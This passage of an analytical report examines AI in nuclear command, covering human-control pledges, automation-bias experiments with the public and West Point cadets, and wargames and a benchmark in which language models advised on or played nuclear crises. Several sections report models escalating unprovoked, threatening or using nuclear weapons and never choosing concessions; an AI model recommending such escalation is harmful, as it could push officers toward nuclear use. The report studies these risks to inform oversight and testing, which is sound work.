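Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 is mostly about what happens after the decision. Congress declared that AI should not compromise the working of weapons systems, the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section's official title, given in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes it as a "sense of Congress", a label Congress usually uses for opinions that do not bind the government. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities*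 (2024) reported that Biden and Xi had agreed to the same policy, but the two texts cover different stages.

The fullest survey of these commitments, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, October 2025), reports that France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that endorsed human control of nuclear decisions at a 2024 summit on military AI. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out in the future.

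Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control. Their officials feared that promising it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States therefore dropped the promise from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it asked other governments to sign.

In a paper for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a group of states without nuclear weapons warned that design flaws and biased data could cause misinterpretations that lead to nuclear use. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/23, expressed concern that AI-driven decision-making in nuclear command could reduce human control and oversight.

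### The steps before a launch order

Su and colleagues found that no state has fully explained which actions count as critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision. Many actions could qualify. In the United States, Strategic Command and other commands propose, vet and select targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. All of this can happen long before a crisis. Russia's 2024 doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches and to judging how badly a conventional attack threatens the state. In India, one council authorises nuclear use and another supplies it with information and advice.

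Software could influence each of these steps while a person still made the final decision. The table shows one interpretation of what the American promises cover.

| Step | Paper of 2022 | Biden–Xi statement | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and writing plans | Only if "critical" | No | No |
| Detecting and confirming an attack | Probably | No | No |
| Summarising the crisis and proposing options | Probably | No | No |
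| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Assumes that the president decides |
| Checking and carrying out the order | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Even the broad wording of 2022 requires little, since an officer who glanced at a list of targets and clicked "approve" would be involved in choosing them. None of the nuclear promises above lists what a human operator needs, but a 2024 UN report on talks about autonomous conventional weapons does. Its list includes sufficient information about the weapon and its circumstances, and the ability to exercise judgement, change the mission and switch the system off.

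AI seems to be spreading fastest in the steps that the promises cover least. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to its mission because it helps to interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted him in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball worried that speed would weaken oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. The commander's remark does not show that AI is interpreting missile warnings, since Strategic Command has many other uses for data.

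### An experiment in nine countries

How much protection these promises give depends on how often people correct a machine's errors. People can fail by trusting the machine too much (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Both too much and too little trust in machines have contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the American Patriot missile's automated identification system helped cause two accidents that killed three people, partly because crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to later research on automation bias, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

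*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. The researchers recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

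In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in training, and they randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, while those who know more are aware of its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers trust a warning tool more than they should.

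The evidence for that is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The advice was often right, so a low rate of changing answers could mean either good judgement or stubbornness. The drop among the best informed also depends on relatively few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted mistakes, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

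| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change after right advice, share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row matters most for nuclear warning because it estimates how often people follow an AI that is wrong. The cadets did so less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, though they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, but they still followed a wrong AI less often after statistical adjustment for these differences.

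The 44.4 per cent in the last row seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it, so it probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their analysis contains 516 rounds. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which gives about 520 rounds in all. Keeping only the contradictions would have left about half as many.

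The 8.3 per cent figure has the same problem. In some of those rounds the cadet had probably already made the same mistake as the AI, so cadets who started with the right answer must have abandoned it more often than the figure suggests.

### From aircraft to missile warnings

The earlier invented example of a numerical limit assumed that operators missed 1 per cent of false warnings. Using the cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent instead would make the example's risk of an accidental launch about eight times higher. But that figure cannot simply replace the invented one, because experienced warning officers might do much better on a task they have practised for years.

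Officers might also do worse than the participants, because the experiment made independent thinking easy. Participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received the AI's advice. In a missile warning centre, the machine usually reports first, and officers may have nothing comparable to look at. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less to go on.

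The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, which it would be for most equipment. But every tool in a nuclear warning centre would have passed certification, so officers would have the same reason to trust it when it failed. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A very accurate warning tool could therefore leave its users less prepared for its rare mistakes.

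The experiment did not test whether people notice when software stays silent during a real attack. It also did not involve a language model, which could give reasons and answer questions, whereas the AI in the experiment gave only a verdict. But according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and the designs that work best make people check the answer for themselves.

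### The exercises of 2023

Saltini's 2023 project at the European Leadership Network included two tabletop exercises, in which analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from the private sector talked through imagined crises. They explored how a crisis might escalate or calm down if they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis. They tended to trust the AI's advice when it agreed with what they already believed, so those inclined towards aggression found aggressive advice easier to accept. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust AI.

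This is weak evidence about how officers would behave. Saltini describes tendencies without giving rates, and the participants were mostly specialists discussing a crisis, not crews working through one. People at a workshop on the dangers of AI may also be unusually wary of it. The age difference may not be general either, since age had very little effect on how often people changed their answers in Horowitz and Kahn's much larger sample.

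The finding about prior beliefs is the most worrying because it fits the history of VRYAN, the program whose biased results reinforced Soviet leaders' fears in 1983. If leaders question a machine only when it surprises them, they will be least likely to catch a false warning when they already expect an attack.

### How much 1983 proves

People who trust human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, who correctly dismissed a Soviet satellite warning in 1983. Su and colleagues use the same incident to show the danger of relying on an immature, partly automated system. Both uses are fair, but the incident doesn't show how often an officer in his place would have judged correctly. Even if half of the officers who might have been on duty would have reported the warning as a real attack, there was an even chance that the officer on duty would dismiss it.

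Even taken together, the five false alarms described earlier are weak evidence that people reliably catch a machine's errors. If people wrongly accepted one convincing false alarm in five, the chance that all five would end safely would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. American officers also dismissed many lesser alarms, but most never looked convincing enough to reach senior commanders, so they mainly show that people catch obvious errors.

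Petrov was also lucky in the kind of error he faced. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles instead of five, he would have had less reason to doubt them. Software trained on simulated attacks may produce false alarms that look like the attacks officers expect.

### When the AI is the only source

An officer can correct a machine only if something she knows would be different if the machine were wrong. Suppose that everything she knows about an attack comes from one AI summary, and that the summary reads the same whether the attack is real or not. Then

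P(approve | false warning) = P(approve | real warning).

She can become more sceptical, but she will then reject real warnings as often as false ones. The table shows this with invented figures.

| What the officer has | Real warnings approved | Identical false warnings approved |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's summary, which she trusts | 99% | 99% |
| The AI's summary, which she doubts | 50% | 50% |
| The AI's summary and a call to the radar crew | 95% | 5% |

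An officer can check an AI's attack warning by calling a radar crew that does not use the AI, because the crew will usually report something different when the attack is real than when the warning is false. The check does not depend on the officer being cleverer than the software or having more authority. If the crew got their data from the same AI, their confirmation would add nothing.

Few officers would be so dependent on the machine. They know something about politics and about how the software has failed before, and they can notice contradictions, as they did when the displays disagreed in 1980. AI could erode these advantages if it also wrote the political briefing and merged the displays into one consistent picture, because officers would then have less to compare.

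A lack of time can have the same effect, because an officer with no time to check a summary has to rely on it. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said there had been only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A human in the loop would have little chance to correct an AI in that time.

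Participants in the 2023 exercises also wanted separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data. A government could act on this by promising that the people who approve a warning will always have at least one source that the AI has not processed, and enough time to consult it. This would be much more useful than promising human control alone.

### Trials with serving crews

Better evidence would have to come from serving warning crews. In a convincing trial, they would use a realistic copy of their system during ordinary shifts, including the last hours of a night shift. Most of the AI's reports would be correct, so that crews did not learn to expect mistakes. Testers would plant a few errors, including both false alarms and missed attacks. Some crews would work without AI, and some would have a direct line to the sensor sites while others did not. Comparing the groups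 would show how much protection people added and whether it depended on independent information.

The trial would have to run on separate equipment, because an error planted in the live system could cause a false alarm like the one test data caused in 1979.

The test would also need to be large. If crews miss 1 planted error in 100, there is about a 5 per cent chance that they will catch 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, a command would therefore need crews to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss, for example six for each of 50 crews. Testing tired and rested crews separately would double that number, and showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 errors. These figures assume that each test is independent, but members of one crew may keep making the same mistake.

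Strategic Command commands the American crews, but it is also one of the main advocates of AI, so someone else should choose the errors used to test the crews and check the results. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their AI tools, and for independent audits. A fail-safe review could include such an audit, and Su and colleagues want these reviews to consider failures of AI models.

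The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) recommends that nuclear states hold regular fail-safe reviews and be more open about their safety measures. It suggests that Britain tell Parliament and the public more, and that Britain, France and the United States write a joint paper on the subject for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could use it to disclose whether they had tested their crews and what miss rate they would accept, without revealing the test scenarios to an enemy.

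Researchers outside government could start sooner, with an unclassified imitation of a warning display. The cadet study, co-written by a researcher at West Point, shows that academics can get access to soldiers. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with sergeants, officers later in their careers and members of other services, and testing people in teams. A team might catch an error that one person missed, or its junior members might keep quiet because a senior officer trusted the machine.

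Neither kind of trial could measure how well presidents catch errors. A command can test hundreds of officers, but only one person at a time holds the authority to launch, and a president has little time to go through 300 planted errors. Former officials could stand in for the president, but they would know that no missiles were coming.

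## What simulated crises show about escalation

No nuclear-armed state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another, so researchers invent crises and record what the players do. These wargames are among the best evidence of how people might behave in a nuclear crisis, although the players know the danger is not real. In the past few years, researchers have also given the leaders' roles to language models.

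In a large game with human players, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in a severe crisis. When language models played each other in a different set of games, at least one side crossed what the researcher called the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers designed the games, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

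Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report a game with 580 players in 115 teams, designed to test whether a weakness in NC3 would push a state to fire first. Many scholars fear that it would, because a government that expects hackers to disable its weapons has a reason to launch while it still can.

Researchers rarely repeated older wargames with the same starting conditions, so it was hard to tell whether a result came from the situation or from the players. Here every team faced the same crisis. Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt, claimed the region and hinted at nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. For each scenario,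 the teams wrote a response plan, choosing from 16 actions. No opponent responded to their plans.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither applied to the fourth.

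| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It could hack the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour could hack it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent put their forces on alert.

Fear of being hacked did not lead to early nuclear use. Many players who could be hacked but could not hack the neighbour said this made them more cautious, since they doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that could hack the neighbour and were safe themselves were more confident and more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of them used the cyber weapon, and some combined it with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

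The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent of a group is only about six teams. But about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 500.

Many of the vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or proposed to automate the launch, to make sure they could retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour so. An intrusion into a computer network could therefore start a nuclear war. These plans show that some players find a "dead hand" tempting, but Schneider and colleagues do not report what share of teams made them.

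The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon implausibly effective, to see whether even an extreme capability would change behaviour. They say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless the target has a highly centralised NC3 with few backups. A 2026 follow-up, *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, argues that central nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. The game may therefore be a better guide to a state with a few command hubs than to the United States, which has 200 or more systems.

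### Whether players behave like leaders

Players face little personal risk, and only 16 per cent of those in the hacking game described themselves as nuclear experts. Schneider and colleagues defend the method by arguing that real decisions in nuclear crises are too rare and secret to study directly, and that several hours of group debate resemble cabinet deliberations more closely than a survey does.

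Another defence is that the researchers were comparing groups. If the lack of real danger makes every team equally bold, the measured rate of nuclear use will be wrong, but the difference between the groups may still be accurate.

Simulated crises are less useful for studying fear. A player who learns that hackers could disable her country's weapons loses nothing by waiting, whereas a president in the same position might be terrified. The finding that vulnerable teams held back is therefore the least likely to hold in a real crisis. The finding about overconfidence seems more reliable, because people can be overconfident about an imaginary weapon as easily as about a real one.

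The choice of method can also change the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares results from a survey and an experimental wargame, SIGNAL, on whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. They appeared to in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. The evidence that automated nuclear threats made British MPs less willing to defy Russia also comes from a survey, so that effect might be weaker too if the MPs had to debate the decision at length.

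### Eight nations run by one language model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate about language models in crises. The study used a single language model to play eight fictional nations loosely based on real ones. Some wanted to overturn the world order and others to preserve it.

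Each simulation started with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation wrote its private reasoning, then chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. It could also send messages. A second language model summarised the consequences, which fed into the next turn.

Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions by severity and turned them into an escalation score. The score makes models easy to compare, but it depends on the weight given to each action. If a blockade scored 10 and a nuclear strike 50 (invented figures), five blockades would score the same as one nuclear strike.

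All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in the neutral situation. The nations tended to enter arms races, and the models sometimes escalated suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict. In rare cases, a nation used nuclear weapons. Some of the written reasoning cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All are now obsolete, so the results are no guide to how a model that a command might use today would behave. The researchers also warned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the models' behaviour. The method is still useful, as is the evidence that a model can escalate without being provoked.

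*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models escalate more than people by comparing them with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, saying that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. It also notes that the game had no nuclear options. The wargame is therefore evidence that models and experts differ in a crisis, but it doesn't show which of them would use nuclear weapons sooner.

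### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and moved at the same time.

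Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games and that 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The table shows how often each model crossed his thresholds. Each model appears 14 times because it played both sides in the game against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
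| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates actual nuclear use. Payne gave every action a number and counted anything at 450 or above as tactical use. But threatening a strategic strike is numbered 850 and a final warning 950, so a model that went straight from conventional war to a threat would seem to count as having used a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

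All-out war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it. The other two cases resulted from a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear move with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold much more often in games with a deadline. It did so in all eight games that would end on a fixed turn, compared with one of its six open-ended games. The games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem far more restrained than it turned out to be.

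No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in.

The game's rules offer a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, so a concession gave territory to the opponent. A big enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, and some of their instructions encouraged escalation by telling a rising power that the opportunity might not come again. A fairer test would include a compromise that ended the crisis and left both sides with something. If the models still refused to concede, Payne's interpretation would be much stronger.

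### 151 scenarios and eight models

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the AI company Scale AI, used short questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote the benchmark's 151 scenarios. Escalation is the subject of 76, and 25 each cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and whether to build nuclear weapons. The questions have no correct answers and are meant to find tendencies, meaning patterns in a model's output.

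One escalation scenario describes a war in which conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model advises that state and chooses from five options:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to some versions. They gave every prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers. They measure escalation mainly by the share of answers that threaten or use nuclear force, with every scenario counting equally.

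| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
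| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

The first two columns are shares of answers and the last two are shares of prompts.

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended nuclear threats fairly often. They were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers came from prompts that it answered differently on another run, so an officer who asked once might receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear war that he might not have received if he had asked again. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

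A model's tendency to escalate was a poor guide to its answers on other questions. Claude was among the less forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

The non-proliferation results may need checking. The paper's worked example labels a military operation "no intervention" and taking no action "high intervention". This may be a misprint, but if the scoring used the same labels, some answers would be counted backwards.

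### How far wording changes the answer

The models' answers depended more on the country they were advising than on the wording. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when the country was North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and an adviser should take them into account. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

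To test the effect of wording, the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Three of the eight models gave a significantly higher share of nuclear answers when the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike.

| Model | No added sentences | Threat to survival and strategic strike |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% |
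| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% |

With a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's increase was significant.

DeepSeek's share rose by about half, a large effect for two added sentences. But the first sentence, in which analysts say the country's survival is in danger, adds information that might also make a human adviser more willing to threaten nuclear force. The researchers always added the two sentences together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from that information and how much from the mere mention of a nuclear strike. If the mention alone had an effect, that would be more worrying, because any aggressive official could produce it by adding a line to a briefing.

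The order of the options also affected the answers. On arms control, where there were only two options, Llama picked the second one listed 65 per cent of the time. The researchers do not consider these effects a major concern, and shuffling the options cancels them out in the averages. But shuffling also means that the five runs of a prompt were not quite identical, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order of the options. A military command that always used the same order would get more consistent answers, but they might all be skewed in the same direction.

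Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the fixed menu had left out answers the models would have chosen. They repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, which the original menu did not allow. The benchmark's figures for how often models refuse arms control therefore look much less reliable than its figures for escalation.

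### The same model in two tests

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 escalation answers, but it crossed Payne's tactical threshold in every one of his games with deadlines.

Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to cross a threshold. A model with a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 54 per cent of 15-turn games (1 − 0.95¹⁵). But with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a turn, the figure would be only 0.15 per cent, so the number of turns explains very little of GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne's broad definitions do not explain all of it either, because some of its moves in those games were nuclear strikes.

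The benchmark and the games put the model in different situations. In the benchmark, it advised a state on a single decision, and its answer had no consequences. In the games, it played the leader, faced an opponent that kept escalating, and would lose on a known date. A model can apparently be very restrained in the first situation but not in the second. A safety test that covers only one of them could badly mislead a buyer, and it is not obvious which is closer to the work a staff officer would give the model.

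This also weakens any comparison with the human teams, who wrote a single plan against an opponent that never responded. Nobody has tested people in Payne's game, which sets deadlines and gives territory to the more aggressive side. Human players might show more restraint, but the territorial reward could make them escalate too.

### Hundreds of runs

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues that the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation because their scenarios are abstract. His own simulations also use a language model, but they concern a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and a wider war in 2035 that also involves Russia. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and has it weigh escalation against restraint.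 He runs each simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions.

Keay describes his simulations as exploratory rather than predictive. In them, a state usually turns to nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is at stake. Strikes tend to be limited and usually lead to a stalemate or a pause. He reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions.

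That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he used lessons from human exercises to design the simulations. Strategists have also written about limited nuclear war for decades, and a model trained on their work may simply repeat it.

More runs would not remove this problem. If 30 of 300 runs end in nuclear use, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, and 30,000 runs would cut it to about a third of a point. That would measure very precisely what the model writes when given that material, which could still be far from what governments would do.

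Running a simulation many times can help find possibilities that planners have overlooked. If a few runs out of several hundred reach nuclear use through an attack on a shared satellite, planners can examine that route themselves, which is worthwhile even if the model overstates how often it would happen.

### Imitation, prompts and launch authority

One objection to all these studies is that the models are only imitating what they have read, including thrillers and Cold War strategy. Payne suggests this could explain why his models treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

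The objection that models may recommend nuclear threats because they were trained on novels is serious for anyone studying how leaders behave. It matters less when deciding whether to install a model, because the recommendation still appears on the officer's screen. It is unclear whether a model would make the same recommendation in real work. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but naming the nations after colours strongly suggested that they wouldn't.

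The influence of prompts and rules is harder to dismiss. Payne replies that a realistic test needs some historical background, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently with the same background. Those differences show that the choice of model matters, but the background could still have influenced all three models. Its effect can't be measured from these games because every game included it.

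Rivera and colleagues reply more convincingly that real users will also give a model goals and historical context. Those users need to know if its advice changes with the prompt. Studies should therefore vary the prompts and rules and report the range of results. The benchmark does this for a few sentences, but Payne's study does not do it for its rules.

Critics also point out that nobody is known to be giving a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will keep control, more than SIPRI counts. But both studies are meant to inform the use of models as advisers, and a leader can receive bad advice from a model without the state breaking its promise.

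This reply is right about where the danger lies, but the studies don't show how officers would respond to a model's advice. Most let the model make the decisions, and although the benchmark asked for recommendations, no person received them. A rash recommendation would do little harm if officers ignored it, but it could do a great deal if they accepted it because of automation bias or used it to win an argument with cautious colleagues.

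### What an assessor can use

A defence ministry can use these tests to learn how a particular version of a model responds to particular prompts, how much its answers vary and what changes them. That is enough for some decisions, such as refusing to use a model for crisis advice if it switches too often between nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The ministry could also require the software to run the same question five times, with the options shuffled, and to show officers every answer, so that those relying on DeepSeek would see its contradictions.

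These results go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested, and they have, so a command would have to repeat the tests after each update. It would also have to use its own instructions and documents, because a configured system may behave differently from the basic models that Jensen and colleagues tested, as they warn. Some scenarios would need to be secret, since the benchmark is public and developers could train their models on it.

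These results do not give a yearly probability of nuclear war. An estimate would have to combine how often each kind of crisis occurs with the chance that it ends in nuclear use, as the 2018 model by Baum and colleagues does. Tests of language models measure neither, so the frequency of crises would have to come from another source, such as historical records or expert forecasts. The benchmark counts its 76 escalation scenarios equally, however unlikely they are, so GPT-5.2's 15 per cent rate of nuclear threats is an average over a set of questions, not a forecast for the next crisis. To estimate the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use, an assessor would also have to know whether leaders saw the model's advice and how far it changed their decision.

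Researchers could measure that last effect directly. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames to observe how people and machines work together under pressure. Researchers could put teams through the same crisis, giving some a model's advice and others a briefing from human staff, and compare their decisions.

An experiment comparing the effects of human briefings and a model's advice would be a big undertaking. Suppose that 10 per cent of teams threatened nuclear force after a human briefing and 20 per cent did so after a model's advice. Researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The hacking game took two years and had 115 teams in all.

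## Whether the probability can be estimated from scarce and secret data

Neither crew trials nor simulated crises give the yearly chance of an accidental launch. Yet Saltini and Pan's proposed limit works only if assessors can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000,000 from, say, 1 in 100,000. They can try to estimate the chance from history, tests or expert judgement. Each source rules out some values, but none is nearly precise enough to make that distinction, and governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

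### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear exchange

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. At least two states have had nuclear weapons in the 77 years since then, and none has fired one at another. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear exchange, *p*, was the same every year. The chance of 77 quiet years in a row is then

(1 − p)⁷⁷,

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.8 per cent. Statisticians call that figure the 95 per cent upper bound. A quick way to find it is to divide 3 by the number of quiet years, since 3/77 is about 4 per cent.

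| Yearly chance of an exchange | Chance of 77 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.999% |

A yearly chance of 10 per cent is very hard to reconcile with history. A chance of 1 per cent or less fits easily, and history gives little basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000,000.

A single estimate requires an assumption about how likely each value of *p* was before the data are considered. If every value from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, as Barrett and colleagues assumed for launches after a false alarm, the average estimate after 77 quiet years is 1/79, or 1.3 per cent a year. An analyst might instead treat each tenfold range between 1 in 10,000,000 and 1 as equally likely. The same 77 years then give about 0.1 per cent a year, an elevenfold difference due entirely to the starting assumption.

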